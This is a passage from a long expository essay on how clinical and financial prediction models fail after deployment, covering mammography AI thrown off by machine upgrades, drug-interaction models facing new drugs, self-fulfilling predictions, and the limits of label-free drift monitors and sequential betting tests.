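A new device can change the measurements while patients and their illnesses stay the same. In *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023) ran a commercial AI program called Mia on 55,916 past breast screenings from one Scottish region. Mia scores each set of X-ray images from 0 to 1 and recommends recalling the woman for more tests if the score reaches a threshold. At the vendor's preset threshold, it would have recalled 47.7% of the women, while the screening service had recalled 5.0%. The vendor had calibrated Mia on an older machine from the same manufacturer, but not on the machine the service used.

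The vendor set a new threshold for the site, which revealed a second problem. Mia's recall rate jumped on four of the five machines, on dates that differed between machines. The information stored with each image showed that the jumps coincided with an upgrade of the machine's software from version 1.7 to 1.8.

| | Monthly recall rate before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | 8.3% to 13.2% | 23.8% to 38.6% |
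| First human reader | 3.8% to 6.9% | 2.5% to 7.9% |

Nobody had altered Mia during the study. The machines were upgraded on different dates, and a change in the women who came for screening would be unlikely to match those dates machine by machine, so this is unusually good evidence that the upgrade was the cause. The upgrade changed how a machine turns breast tissue into an image, so the same score no longer meant the same risk. The new analyser in the blood marker example had a similar effect, except that here the human readers carried on as before.

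With a separate threshold for each version, Mia would have recalled 13.0% of the women, still above the British limit of 9%, and caught 277 of 303 cancers found at screening, compared with 261 for the first human reader. The problem did not show in Mia's AUROC, which was 0.95 over the whole dataset, including the images from after the upgrade.

Every image file recorded the version number, but making it an input would not have prevented the failure, because no image from before the upgrade could show what version 1.8 would do. Even existing versions can be scarce in training data. *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* describes a collection of about 40,000 screening studies in which version 1.7 for this type of machine accounts for 1.8% and version 1.8 for 2.5%.

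Staff would quickly notice a program that recalled a third of all women. An error in the other direction is more dangerous because it looks like a quiet month. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, tested another commercial program on 22,673 Swiss screenings from three makes of machine. They first used one threshold for all three, then chose the best threshold for each:

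| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median score out of 100 | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Women flagged, shared threshold | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.0% |
| Screen-detected cancers missed, shared threshold | 2 of 62 | 2 of 20 | 12 of 33 |
| Screen-detected cancers missed, own threshold | 4 of 62 | 2 of 20 | 8 of 33 |

The gap in scores remained after Blum and colleagues adjusted for age, breast density and other differences between the women. A separate threshold for the Philips machine recovered only four of the twelve cancers missed on it, even though the researchers chose that threshold on the same data. The vendor had trained the program mostly on images from other makes, and no threshold can restore information the program fails to extract. This study compared machines in use at the same time, but a clinic that replaced a Siemens machine with a Philips one would face the same drop.

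A trial run can catch such problems before they affect anyone. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's program at 12 London sites in 2023 without showing its results to the people treating the women. They had set the program's recall threshold using data from 2016. At the two screening services, the program recalled 11.3% and 12.3% of women, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks they raised the threshold, and the program's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. Newer machines may partly explain the high initial rates, since in the older data the program recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a newer Hologic model and 6.3% on its predecessor. The population being screened may also have changed since 2016.

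### Drugs that were absent from training

Nobody can test every pair of drugs for dangerous interactions, so researchers train models to predict them. The usual test withholds random pairs, so both drugs in a test pair probably appear elsewhere in the training data, but a new drug would not. A stricter test withholds every pair that contains certain drugs. *Multi-view knowledge-guided flow subgraphs with substructure initialization for explainable DDI prediction* compared the two tests using the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted interactions that are real with the share of real interactions found. Existing models averaged 81.8% for familiar drugs and 61.5% for unseen ones.

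Even the stricter test can be too easy, because an "unseen" drug may be a close chemical relative of one in the training data, as Ru, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond unseen entities*. Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking drug-drug interaction prediction methods*, noticed that drugs from the same period tend to resemble each other. They therefore linked all drugs above a chosen level of similarity and put each linked group entirely on the "known" or the "new" side. This division matched real approval dates better than the seven alternatives they examined. Most of the ten methods they tested did much worse under it, although those that used written descriptions of the drugs held up best. *Rethinking Drug-Drug Interaction Modeling as Generalizable Relation Learning* (2026) found that larger models did not generalise better.

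*ColdDDI* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined what makes an unseen drug's interactions predictable. The researchers took 565,731 known interactions among 1,900 approved drugs and fine-tuned a small language model on pairs that excluded some of the drugs. They then tested it on pairs in which both drugs had been excluded. When a database listed an enzyme, transporter or target in the body that could connect the two drugs, the model found 89% to 93% of the interactions. Without such a link, it found 40% to 62%. About two-thirds of known interactions have no listed link, so if the test pairs had the same mix, the model missed roughly a third of the interactions in the test.

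To check that the language model used the link, Liang and colleagues hid the shared molecule. The model's predictions changed a great deal, while several other models that had also received the information gave almost the same answers without it.

This fits what happened with ivacaftor. Many drugs interact because one of them affects an enzyme, such as CYP3A4, that breaks down the other. A model that has learned how known drugs interact this way can apply it to a new drug that affects the same enzyme, because the new drug acts through a variable the model has seen before. If the new drug acts in some other way, what the model has learned is much less useful.

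A truly new drug could be harder still, because all 1,900 drugs were already on the market, with their enzymes and targets on record. The language model's pretraining data may also have included text about some of them, though similar models without fine-tuning did little better than chance.

### When a prediction changes its own outcome

Once a hospital acts on a model's predictions, the model becomes a new cause too. Its alerts lead to treatments that can change the outcomes it predicted, and the training data contain no treatments prompted by alerts.

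Suppose a model gives 200 of a hospital's 1,000 patients a high score. Before anyone sees the scores, 30% of those 200 die, as do 5% of the other 800. The hospital could then use the scores to give high-scoring patients an extra treatment that cuts their risk to 5%. Or it could decide that they are unlikely to benefit from a treatment everyone has been getting and withdraw it from them, which raises their risk to 50%.

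| | Deaths, high score | Deaths, low score | Total deaths | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before use | 60 | 40 | 100 | 0.72 |
| Extra treatment for high scores | 10 | 40 | 50 | 0.50 |
| Treatment withdrawn for high scores | 100 | 40 | 140 | 0.80 |

The model that prevents 50 deaths now appears no better than guessing, and the one that causes 40 deaths appears to have improved. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) shows in general that a model can harm patients and still rank them well after deployment. The survival model for bone cancer could do this if surgeons withheld operations from patients with poor predicted survival and some of those patients died sooner as a result.

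The same paper also proves that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is not useful for deciding on treatment. Suppose the same kinds of patients keep arriving. If 30% of the patients with a predicted risk of 30% died before anyone used the model, and 30% still die, then using it has not changed the death rate at that score. If this is true at every score, the total number of deaths has not changed.

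Retraining can make matters worse. In the hospital that added a treatment, new records show a risk of 5% for everyone. A model trained on them would stop flagging the 200 patients, staff would stop giving the extra treatment, and the old death rate would return. The new model's 5% estimate for these patients would be correct only if they still triggered an alert and got treated.

*Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (2020) analyses a further difficulty, caused by repeated alerts. Suppose a sepsis alert on Monday leads to antibiotics. By Tuesday the patient's temperature has fallen and the score is low, and sepsis never develops. A standard evaluation counts Monday's alert as a false alarm and Tuesday's low score as a correct prediction. The paper considers scoring each patient at a single moment, with the alerts switched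 off until then. The number of alerts followed by the outcome is then the maximum number of cases the system could have prevented from that moment on, though it might prevent fewer. A silent trial like the one in London can provide such data.

Comparing death rates before and after deployment, though seemingly more direct, can mislead because other things change at the same time. The veterans' risk model came to overestimate risk mostly before the pandemic, as deaths and admissions fell. A hospital that had switched on a new alert system in 2019 might well have credited the system with that fall.

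### Who knew about the exception?

McCarthy's qualification problem is that nobody can list everything that might stop an action from working. A developer in 1999 could not have listed checkpoint inhibitors. But by the time these models went wrong, somebody usually knew about the new cause. Oncologists were prescribing the drugs, the manufacturer had stamped the new version number on every image, and hospitals knew when they had switched on an alert. These people did not know, or did not consider, that the change mattered to a particular model. The Scottish radiologists had little reason to suspect the upgrade, since it made no obvious difference to their own readings.

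A hospital could check every new drug, device and upgrade against every model it uses. With 50 models and 200 such changes a year, it would have 10,000 pairs to check, and most would turn out to be harmless. The number of pairs grows as the number of frame axioms did. Dennett's second robot ran out of time on a similar task.

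## Can anomaly detection notice a changed mechanism before outcomes are known?

A hospital that can't check every new drug and device against every model could instead use a program to monitor the models for signs of trouble. The obvious sign is a rise in errors, but nobody can count errors until the outcomes are known. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, puts the wait at 30 to 180 days for fraud and one to three years for consumer loans. In the blood marker example, it is five years. Label-free monitoring looks for failures during that wait, using only a model's inputs and outputs. Counting sepsis alerts per patient is a simple form, because it doesn't require knowing who actually developed sepsis.

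### What a monitor can measure

Lenders often compare new inputs with old ones using the population stability index (PSI). The monitor sorts an input's values into bins and adds up this product over all the bins:

(new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

The PSI is zero if every bin keeps its share, and by a common rule of thumb anything above 0.2 counts as drift. With one bin for high markers and one for low, the three changes in the blood marker example give these values:

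| | Patients with a high marker | PSI | Predictions still right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sicker population | 20% → 50% | 0.42 | yes |
| Cosmetic drug | 20% → 10% | 0.08 | not for low markers |
| Protective drug | 20% → 20% | 0 | not for high markers |

The rule produces an alarm only for the harmless change.

The PSI covers one input at a time, so it can miss a change in how inputs vary together. Other measures compare whole records. The earth mover's distance is the least effort needed to turn the old set of records into the new one, where effort is the amount moved times the distance it moves. Maximum mean discrepancy compares how similar records are within each set with how similar they are across the two sets. To test whether a distance could be due to chance, the monitor can pool the old and new records, split them at random many times, and check how often the distance is at least as large.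 This is slow with millions of records, so *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025) compares many small batches instead of two large sets.

A monitor can apply the same tests to the model's outputs or track how uncertain the model is. Sethi and Kantardzic (2017), in *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data*, count the cases that fall in a classifier's margin, the region close to the boundary between its answers. They wanted to avoid the cost of labeling by hand, which they estimated at $50,000 a day to label 0.5% of Twitter's daily posts for a hate speech classifier. Another option is to train several models on the same records and measure how often they disagree.

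### Why the protective drug sets off no alarm

Suppose a monitor takes the inputs of 1,000 patients at a time, calculates a number T from them, and sounds an alarm if T is above a threshold. Its designers set the threshold so that 5% of batches cause an alarm when nothing has changed. Then the protective drug arrives. It doesn't affect the marker, so the readings in each batch have the same distribution as before. T depends only on those readings, so its distribution is the same too, and 5% of batches still cause an alarm. An alarm therefore gives no information about whether the drug is in use.

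The argument works for any T, such as the PSI. T could also be the model's average prediction or the amount of disagreement among a hundred models trained on the old records, since a fixed model's predictions depend only on its inputs. Larger batches don't help. Tan and colleagues state the general rule that, without outcomes, one can detect only changes that involve P(X).

Solozobov tested whether monitoring could detect a changed mechanism in 1.37 million Lending Club loans. He trained a simple model on the loans from 2008 and calculated four measures for each year from 2009 to 2018: the population stability index (PSI) of the inputs, the PSI of the model's scores, and two measures of the model's confidence. To imitate a changed mechanism, he flipped the recorded outcomes of some loans, from 3% in 2009 to 25% from 2013 onwards, without changing the inputs. In all ten years, all four measures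 were identical to those calculated with the real outcomes. Adding noise to three of the inputs did change the measures, but flipping outcomes as well made no further difference.

This result was certain because the monitors never read the outcomes. It shows that the software works as intended, and Solozobov describes it as a structural verification. The unaltered data are more informative. Borrowers and lending standards had changed so much since 2008 that the overall alert level was "critical" in every year from 2011 to 2018. A lender would have seen the same alerts whether or not a quarter of the outcomes had been flipped.

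A lender could stop the constant alerts by comparing each year with the year before, but this can miss changes that spread slowly, as new drugs and products often do. Hinder and colleagues call this pattern gradual drift. Suppose the cosmetic drug takes ten years to bring the share of high markers down from 20% to 10%, one percentage point a year. The PSI from one year to the next is about 0.001, which is too low to ever trigger an alert.

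Solozobov also suggests that if models start to disagree while the inputs show no drift, a changed mechanism is a likely cause. This conflicts with the study's own argument. If the models are fixed and P(X) is the same, they disagree exactly as often as before. More disagreement would therefore mean that the inputs had changed in a way the other monitors didn't detect, or that somebody had altered one of the models. Disagreement could reveal a changed mechanism if one of the models had been trained on newer outcomes, but then the monitoring would no longer be label-free.

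### When the outcome leaves a trace in the inputs

The argument fails if the outcome affects something that the hospital later records as an input. A heart attack, for example, can leave a scar that shows on an ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Suppose patients return after five years for an ECG, and it is abnormal for everyone who has had a heart attack and for 5% of the others. Before the protective drug, 12% + 0.05 × 88% = 16.4% of returning patients have an abnormal ECG. Once everyone in the high group takes the drug, the figure is 6% + 0.05 × 94% = 10.7%. A monitor that includes the ECGs can detect this change, although the marker readings look the same as before.

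In this case the monitor gives no earlier warning, since anyone who waits five years for the ECGs could count the heart attacks instead. The exception is useful when the trace appears in the data before anyone has confirmed the outcome. Medical images are a good example, because lung disease changes a chest X-ray straight away, while a reliable diagnosis needs an expert.

### Hospital monitors in the first wave of COVID-19

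In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) tested this with 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada. Their classifier looks for 14 findings, which do not include COVID-19. The monitor reduced each image to 512 numbers, combined these with the classifier's 14 outputs, and compared samples of 500 images from different months. It detected the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, both with a delay, while the classifier's average AUROC hardly changed.

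Hazy patches in both lungs had been uncommon before March 2020, so the virus probably explains part of the alarm. But people with other complaints were also staying away from hospital, which would change the images too, and the monitor can't separate the two causes. The steady AUROC suggests that the classifier was still ranking images well on its 14 findings, though the labels used to score it came from a program that reads radiologists' reports, and Kore and colleagues warn that such labels can also drift.

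Kore and colleagues also measured how large a change has to be before the monitor detects it. With samples of 4,000 images, replacing 5% of them with images of patients aged 18 to 35 was enough. For patients over 65 it took 30%, and they don't know why. For men it took 40%, and with samples of 500 images, the monitor didn't detect any increase they tried in the share of men. A small clinic might need months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

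In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) monitored a model that predicts whether a patient will die in hospital within two weeks. They used records of 143,049 patients from seven Toronto hospitals and compared the model's outputs before and after several known changes:

| Change | Did the monitor detect it? |
|---|---|
| COVID-19, all pandemic records together | no |
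| COVID-19, in 14-day windows | yes, in April 2020 |
| More sensitive troponin test (for heart damage) at two hospitals | no |
| Different number of BNP tests (for heart failure) at one hospital | yes |
| Different number of D-dimer tests (for blood clots) at one hospital | yes |

The first two rows show that whether a monitor detects a shift depends heavily on the period it compares. The April shift coincided with the first wave and the first lockdown, and the monitor missed it when the researchers pooled April with the surrounding months. The changes in BNP and D-dimer testing came with a drop of 0.12 in AUROC for patients with respiratory diseases, so those alarms were useful. The missing alarm for troponin is harder to interpret. The new test may have hardly affected the model. But because the monitor compared only outputs, it could also have missed a change in which patients got high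 scores if the number who did stayed about the same.

Subasri and colleagues also retrained the model whenever the monitor detected a shift, and report that during the pandemic this raised its AUROC by 0.44 compared with not retraining. That is hard to believe, because AUROC can't exceed 1, so the model without retraining would have scored at most 0.56, little better than guessing. It had scored between 0.75 and 0.87 for the main groups of diseases. The retraining also used recorded deaths, so only the decision to retrain was made without outcome data.

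In a third study, *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021) trained a model on emergency visits to Southampton General Hospital in England to predict which patients would be admitted. They tracked how much each input contributed to the predictions using SHAP values, which divide each prediction among its inputs. In early March 2020, breathing rate was already contributing more than usual, although the AUROC had not measurably fallen. Over the whole pandemic period they tested, it fell from 0.856 to 0.826.

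The hospital's records had no category for COVID-19 at first, so staff entered vague complaints such as "unwell adult" and recorded breathing problems in another field. These entries helped the monitor but would have been a poor basis for a diagnosis. Breathing rate had also become more important in December 2019, which Duckworth and colleagues think may have been due to flu.

They say that they can't formally detect concept drift, meaning a change in P(Y|X), and that it is hard to tell whether concept drift or an input shift lowered the AUROC. SHAP values can't settle the question because they depend only on the model and its inputs, so they stay the same if P(Y|X) changes but the inputs don't.

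### Changes that the chosen score hides

A monitor can also miss a clear change in the data if the number it calculates stays the same. Johan Hallberg Szabadváry studied this problem in conformal test martingales, which score each new case for how typical it is and rank that score among the earlier ones. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. An imaginary gambler bets that some ranks will come up more often than others, at odds that are fair if all ranks are equally likely. The gambler is very unlikely to win a lot unless the distribution of scores has changed, so large winnings are a sign that the data have changed.

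Hallberg Szabadváry (2026), in *Conformal Blindness*, gives an example with one input and one outcome. At first both average 0, and the expected outcome is always half the input. The score is how probable the outcome is, given the input, according to that original relation. Two changes have very different results:

- Both averages move to 2. The gambler's fortune grows past 10²⁵⁵.
- The average input moves to 20 and the average outcome to 10. The fortune shrinks, although the new data lie nowhere near the old.

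In the first case, the expected outcome for any given input has risen by 1, so the old predictions are wrong. In the second, the expected outcome is still half the input. This is an input shift, because P(X) has changed enormously but P(Y|X) has not changed. The predictions are as good as before, so the missing alarm does no harm. The score also uses the true outcome, so this monitor needs labels.

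Solozobov cites this paper as a formal account of changes that preserve P(X) and alter P(Y|X), but its example is the reverse. The difference matters in practice because almost any input monitor would detect a move from 0 to 20, but none can detect the protective drug.

A second paper gives an example of a harmful change that was missed. In *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales*, Hallberg Szabadváry (2026) trained a classifier on images of handwritten digits and used its confidence in its top answer as the score, which can be computed without knowing outcomes. For each digit in a test sequence, he found the five handwritten letters with the closest scores and substituted one of them. The monitor quickly detected an ordinary sequence of letters but did not detect the matched ones. The classifier was now labeling letters as digits, with the same spread of confidence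 as before.

The images contained the information, but the score discarded it by reducing 784 pixels to one number. Hallberg Szabadváry proves that if the cases are independent, no monitor of this type that uses the score can detect a change that preserves the score's distribution. A different score may detect it. The best score for a particular change is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a case is after the change than before. This score hides no part of the change, but calculating it requires knowing in advance what the new data will look like. A designer who expects letters can build a monitor for them, but can't do the same for a change they haven't thought of.

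Another remedy is to use several scores at once. In the example with the move from 0 to 20, adding a score for the distance from the old average would detect the change. But each extra score adds another chance of a false alarm. If the designers raise the thresholds to compensate, subtle changes become harder to detect.

### Alarms over harmless changes

Given enough records, even a trivial difference is statistically significant. Solozobov mentions a 2022 study by Eck and colleagues of deployed supply-chain models, in which every drift test was highly significant but none of the results mattered in practice. Sethi and Kantardzic explain that a test on the data alone can't identify which changes matter, because the same shift can ruin one classifier and leave another unaffected when the two rely on different features.

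In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) tested monitors on changes they knew to be harmless. They used two public chest X-ray classifiers, each of which turns an image into 1,024 numbers and calculates its outputs from weighted sums of those numbers. Many changes to the numbers cancel out in the sums. If an output depended only on a + b, for example, raising a by 1 and lowering b by 1 would leave it the same. Badea and colleagues altered the numbers in this way at three strengths for each classifier, leaving every output unchanged. A monitor on a summary of the internal numbers raised an alarm all six times, and a monitor on the outputs never did.

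Badea and colleagues then altered the images in 30 ways, such as blurring, rotating and brightening them. The internal monitor detected 97% of these changes and the output monitor 52%. But the internal monitor's readings were no better than a constant guess at predicting how much the Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, would worsen. The average change in the predicted probabilities had less than half the error of that guess. When they measured harm by the loss of AUROC instead, the internal monitor was the better guide. So a hospital has to decide which kind of failure it is worried about before it chooses a monitor. All 30 changes were to the images, so the study doesn't show how either monitor would respond to a new treatment.

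Out-of-distribution detectors check single inputs instead of batches, and flag any that seem to come from outside the training distribution. Many flag an input if the classifier is unsure about it, or if the classifier's internal representation of it is far from those of the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that neither property is the same as being out of distribution. A digit classifier may be unsure about a badly written 4 that could be a 9, even if its training data were full of such digits, and confident about a letter it has never seen. Li and colleagues find that larger models, more data and training on examples of outliers do not fix this.

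Even a perfect detector of this kind would miss the protective drug, because the drug leaves the inputs unchanged.

### Monitors designed for harmful changes

Some newer methods try to sound an alarm only when a model's errors increase. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train a second model to predict the size of the first model's error from the inputs. They use old cases with known outcomes to choose a cutoff for the predicted error, so that few cases above it have small errors. The monitor then flags every new case above the cutoff and sounds an alarm when the share of flagged cases is clearly higher than the share of large errors in the old data.

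The second model doesn't have to predict errors very well. In Amoukou and colleagues' tests on house prices, bicycle rentals, loans and health surveys, it explained less than 30% of the variation in errors. It still flagged between 40% and 90% of the large errors, and usually fewer than a quarter of its flags were wrong. To create a harmful shift, they removed most records of one kind from the training data, such as those with a high value of some input, and gradually brought them back later. The first model did badly on these records because it had seen so few of them, so the problem was a change in the inputs.

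Their guarantee against false alarms assumes that the share of cases flagged despite a small error doesn't rise after deployment. They don't claim this always holds exactly, but they found only small violations in realistic settings. The guarantee does not cover missed alarms. The second model is itself a trained predictor, and it assumes that the errors for a given input will stay the same, which may not be true if P(Y|X) changes. The method therefore applies the blanket frame axiom to the error instead of the outcome, and the protective drug does not change the share of patients flagged.

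An increase in error doesn't always mean that the model needs repair, either. When the share of patients with a high marker rises from 20% to 50%, the model's average squared error rises from 0.086 to 0.144, because heart attacks are harder to predict among patients with a 40% risk than among those with a 5% risk. An alarm would be correct by this method's definition of harm, even though every predicted risk is still right.

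Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, use disagreement between versions of a model instead. Their network learns a range of plausible final layers, from which they draw many slightly different versions of the model. On familiar data, they record the largest share of cases on which any version disagrees with the main model, and repeat this many times to find the normal range. In use, the monitor raises an alarm if the largest disagreement is above, say, 95% of those values. They expect the versions to agree where training data were plentiful and diverge where the data provide little information.

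This can separate harmful input shifts from harmless ones, but Nguyen and colleagues define the problem as one where the inputs have changed. Their guarantees also depend on assumptions about the kind of change and how outcomes relate to inputs. With the protective drug, every version has learned from the same old records that a high marker means a 40% risk, so they would all make the same wrong prediction.

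Kore and colleagues suggest using input monitors to decide when to pay experts to label new cases. This saves money, but a hospital that checked its models only after an alarm would discover the protective drug's effect only by accident. Some checks have to be scheduled regularly, and Solozobov recommends periodic audits that use known outcomes to catch changes no input monitor can detect.

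## Once outcomes arrive, can the changed mechanism be found?

A hospital that checks its model against recorded heart attacks can discover the protective drug's effect, which no monitor of earlier inputs could detect. The model predicts that 40% of patients with a high marker will have a heart attack, and now only 10% do. But outcomes arrive late, and some never arrive. Even a clear result doesn't show why the risk changed, and the right repair depends on the reason.

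### Betting against the old model

One way to make the comparison is with a bet. A gambler starts with $1 and bets all of it on each high-marker patient in turn, at odds that are fair if the model's 40% is right. The gambler believes the risk is now 10%, so 10% of the money goes on a heart attack and 90% on none. Each heart attack multiplies the money by 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, and each patient without one multiplies it by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. If the model is right, the average multiplier is 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 1.5 = 1, so the gambler can't expect to gain, but the money tends to grow if the risk is really 10%.

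How fast it grows is easiest to see with logarithms. If p is the old risk and q the new one, the natural logarithm of the money rises on average by this amount per patient, in units called nats:

q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

For the protective drug, this is 0.1 × ln(0.25) + 0.9 × ln(1.5) = −0.139 + 0.365 = 0.226 nats. Evidence of 100 to 1 against the old model means turning $1 into $100, which takes ln(100) = 4.605 nats. That requires 4.605/0.226, or about 20, patients.

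The cosmetic drug is much harder to detect, because it raises the risk for a low marker only from 5% to 8.9%:

| | Risk | A heart attack multiplies the money by | No heart attack multiplies it by | Nats per patient | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protective drug, high marker | 40% → 10% | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.226 | about 20 |
| Cosmetic drug, low marker | 5% → 8.9% | 1.78 | 0.96 | 0.013 | about 350 |

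The actual number varies by chance. Twelve high-marker patients in a row without a heart attack would be enough, since 1.5¹² is about 130. *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (2025) proves lower limits on the wait that grow as the nats per case shrink, so a better test can't eliminate the wait.

The calculation also assumes the gambler knows the new risk, which nobody does at first. One solution is to divide the dollar equally among four gamblers with different guesses. The one who guesses correctly must turn 25 cents into $100, which takes about 26 patients for the protective drug and 460 for the cosmetic one.

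If the model is right, the chance that the money ever reaches $100 is at most 1 in 100, however long the betting lasts. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) relies on this result, which Jean Ville published in 1939. The result lets the hospital look at the total after every patient and stop whenever it likes. Ordinary significance tests don't allow this, because their false-alarm rate is correct only if the number of cases is fixed in advance, as *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) points out.

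Podkopaev and Ramdas track a model's average error instead of comparing each predicted risk with the outcomes. Their test raises an alarm when a cautious low estimate of the model's current error is above a cautious high estimate of its original error. In *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, Timans and colleagues (2025) use betting to test whether the expected error has passed an agreed limit.

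Either test would miss the protective drug if it used squared error. A prediction of 40% has a squared error of 0.36 if the patient has a heart attack and 0.16 if not. The drug makes heart attacks rarer, so the model's average squared error falls from 0.086 to 0.074, even though its prediction for high-marker patients is now four times too high.

### How long the outcomes take

A large company usually has enough outcomes to detect a changed mechanism, but it may wait years for them. Solozobov gives a range of one to three years for consumer loans. Reports of suspected money laundering can also take years to resolve. Suppose a lender makes 1,000 loans a month and learns after two years whether each borrower repaid. If the mechanism changes today, one month's outcomes may be enough to show it, but the first of them won't arrive for two years. By then the lender will have made another 24,000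 loans with the old model.

Partial outcomes can shorten the wait. Suppose the 40% risk is spread evenly over the five years, so that 8% of high-marker patients have a heart attack in the first year, and the drug cuts this to 2%. Each patient then provides only 0.034 nats of evidence, so the test requires about 135 patients instead of 20, but only one year of follow-up. The result could mislead if the drug merely delays heart attacks. Similarly, Solozobov reports that the payment company Stripe uses disputed payments as an early sign that a fraud model is getting worse.

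Sometimes the outcome is available at once, but an expert has to look at each case to determine it. In *Time to Retrain?*, Pham, Premkumar and colleagues (2024) developed a method for this situation at Ericsson, the telecoms company. The method groups recent cases by similarity, and experts label a few from each group, at most 1% of the total. It then gives similar cases the same labels, trains a second model on them, and raises an alarm when it and the original model disagree too often. This can detect a changed P(Y|X) even if the inputs look the same, because the second model has learned from new outcomes. On Ericsson's own data, the method's alarms were 57% more precise than those of an earlier method, with 99% fewer labels. The method doesn't help when the outcome hasn't happened yet, as with a predicted heart attack, because experts have nothing to label.

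### Outcomes that the model's own decisions prevent

Suppose the lender refuses anyone whose predicted risk of default is above 15%, and one group of applicants has a predicted risk of 20%. A large employer then opens in their town, and their real risk falls to 5%. The lender will never find out, because it lends to none of them. If the risk rose among applicants it accepts, the lender would eventually see the defaults. It can therefore learn from its records that it is too generous but not that it is too strict, and retraining on those records doesn't help.

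The lender could accept some of these applicants at random. If their default rate has fallen from 20% to 5%, each loan provides an average of 0.094 nats of evidence for the change, so about 50 loans would be enough for evidence of 100 to 1. If nothing has changed, about 10 of those 50 borrowers will default. A hospital faces a harder choice, because it would have to withhold the treatment that an alert prompts from some patients to learn what happens without it.

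### Telling an input shift from a changed P(Y|X)

In the conformal test martingales that Hallberg Szabadváry studied, a gambler bets on how typical each new case is. These tests can raise an alarm over a harmless input shift, so Prinster and colleagues changed them. Their monitor ranks the model's error on each new case among its errors on old cases. If the new patients are younger than the old ones, it gives the young patients in the old data more weight. The weights come from a classifier trained to tell old inputs from new ones. If only P(X) has changed and the weights are accurate, every rank is equally likely again and the gambler can't expect to profit.

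A second gambler bets on the inputs alone. Prinster and colleagues use the two together for a diagnosis:

| Input monitor | Weighted monitor | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| alarm | no alarm | mild input shift |
| alarm | alarm | input shift too extreme to correct for |
| no alarm | alarm | changed P(Y\|X) |

They tested this on data from a US survey of medical spending, shifting the inputs after the 500th of 3,000 cases. The ordinary monitor raised unnecessary alarms and the weighted one did not. When they changed P(Y|X) instead, with both methods limited to a 1% false-alarm rate, the weighted monitor needed an average of 116 to 190 outcomes to detect the change, depending on the dataset, while Podkopaev and Ramdas's test needed 537 to 803. Under a looser limit, meant for monitoring over a set period, the two methods needed similar numbers of outcomes on two of the three datasets.

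Prinster and colleagues found a gap in the original theory when they used the AI model Claude Opus 5 to review it. The guarantee needs the further assumption that a new case may depend on which cases came before it, but not on their order. They report that the gap doesn't affect their experiments.

The diagnosis can be wrong if P(X) and P(Y|X) change together. The cosmetic drug halves the share of high markers and also raises the risk associated with a low marker. With enough patients, both monitors would raise an alarm, and the table's diagnosis would be "input shift too extreme to correct for". A person could see that this is wrong, since the old records contain plenty of patients with each marker reading. With hundreds of inputs, the mistake would be much harder to spot.

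### Which cases changed?

In *Distribution Shift in Airline Customer Behavior during COVID-19*, Garg, Shukla and colleagues (2021) studied a model that an international airline used to predict whether customers would buy extras with their tickets. Its AUROC fell from 0.75 in training to 0.50 during the pandemic, no better than guessing. To find out whose behavior had changed, they used a causal forest, a collection of decision trees that estimates how much a treatment changes the outcome for different kinds of people. The treatment was the pandemic, and the treated customers were those who booked from March 2020 onwards. For each kind of customer, the forest estimated how much the probability of buying an extra had changed, which is the change in P(Y|X).

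They concluded that both the inputs and the probability of buying had changed. People were booking later, travelling alone and buying one-way tickets. But the forest doesn't show that the pandemic was the cause, because its estimate includes every other difference between the two periods, such as the airline's changes to its flights. The forest also needed six months of bookings from after the change.

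In a simulation from the same study, Garg and colleagues changed only the rate at which customers arrived, yet the forest estimated that 23% of them had become more likely to buy. They take this as a success. But if the simulated customers still chose in the same way, the result was either a false alarm or the effect of something missing from the forest's data, such as which seats were left.

In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) search for groups of cases in which a model got much worse, then test whether a change involving only a few inputs can explain the decline. They applied this to a model that predicts which patients will be readmitted to hospital, trained at an academic hospital and moved to one that serves mainly poorer patients. Accuracy fell by 6.1% on average, but by 15.4% in a group that made up 42% of the new patients. The number of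 emergency visits was the leading explanation for both the input shift and the change in P(Y|X). This led them to suspect that the column's meaning had changed, and they found that the two hospitals had extracted it from their records differently. After they corrected the column, the input shift no longer caused a significant drop in any group.

This diagnosis succeeded, though the statistics only identified a column and people had to find out what was wrong with it. Companies that record where each column comes from can find the problem faster. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that such records can trace a fault to a table or processing step, but don't show how much the fault affects the model.

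### Testing one mechanism at a time

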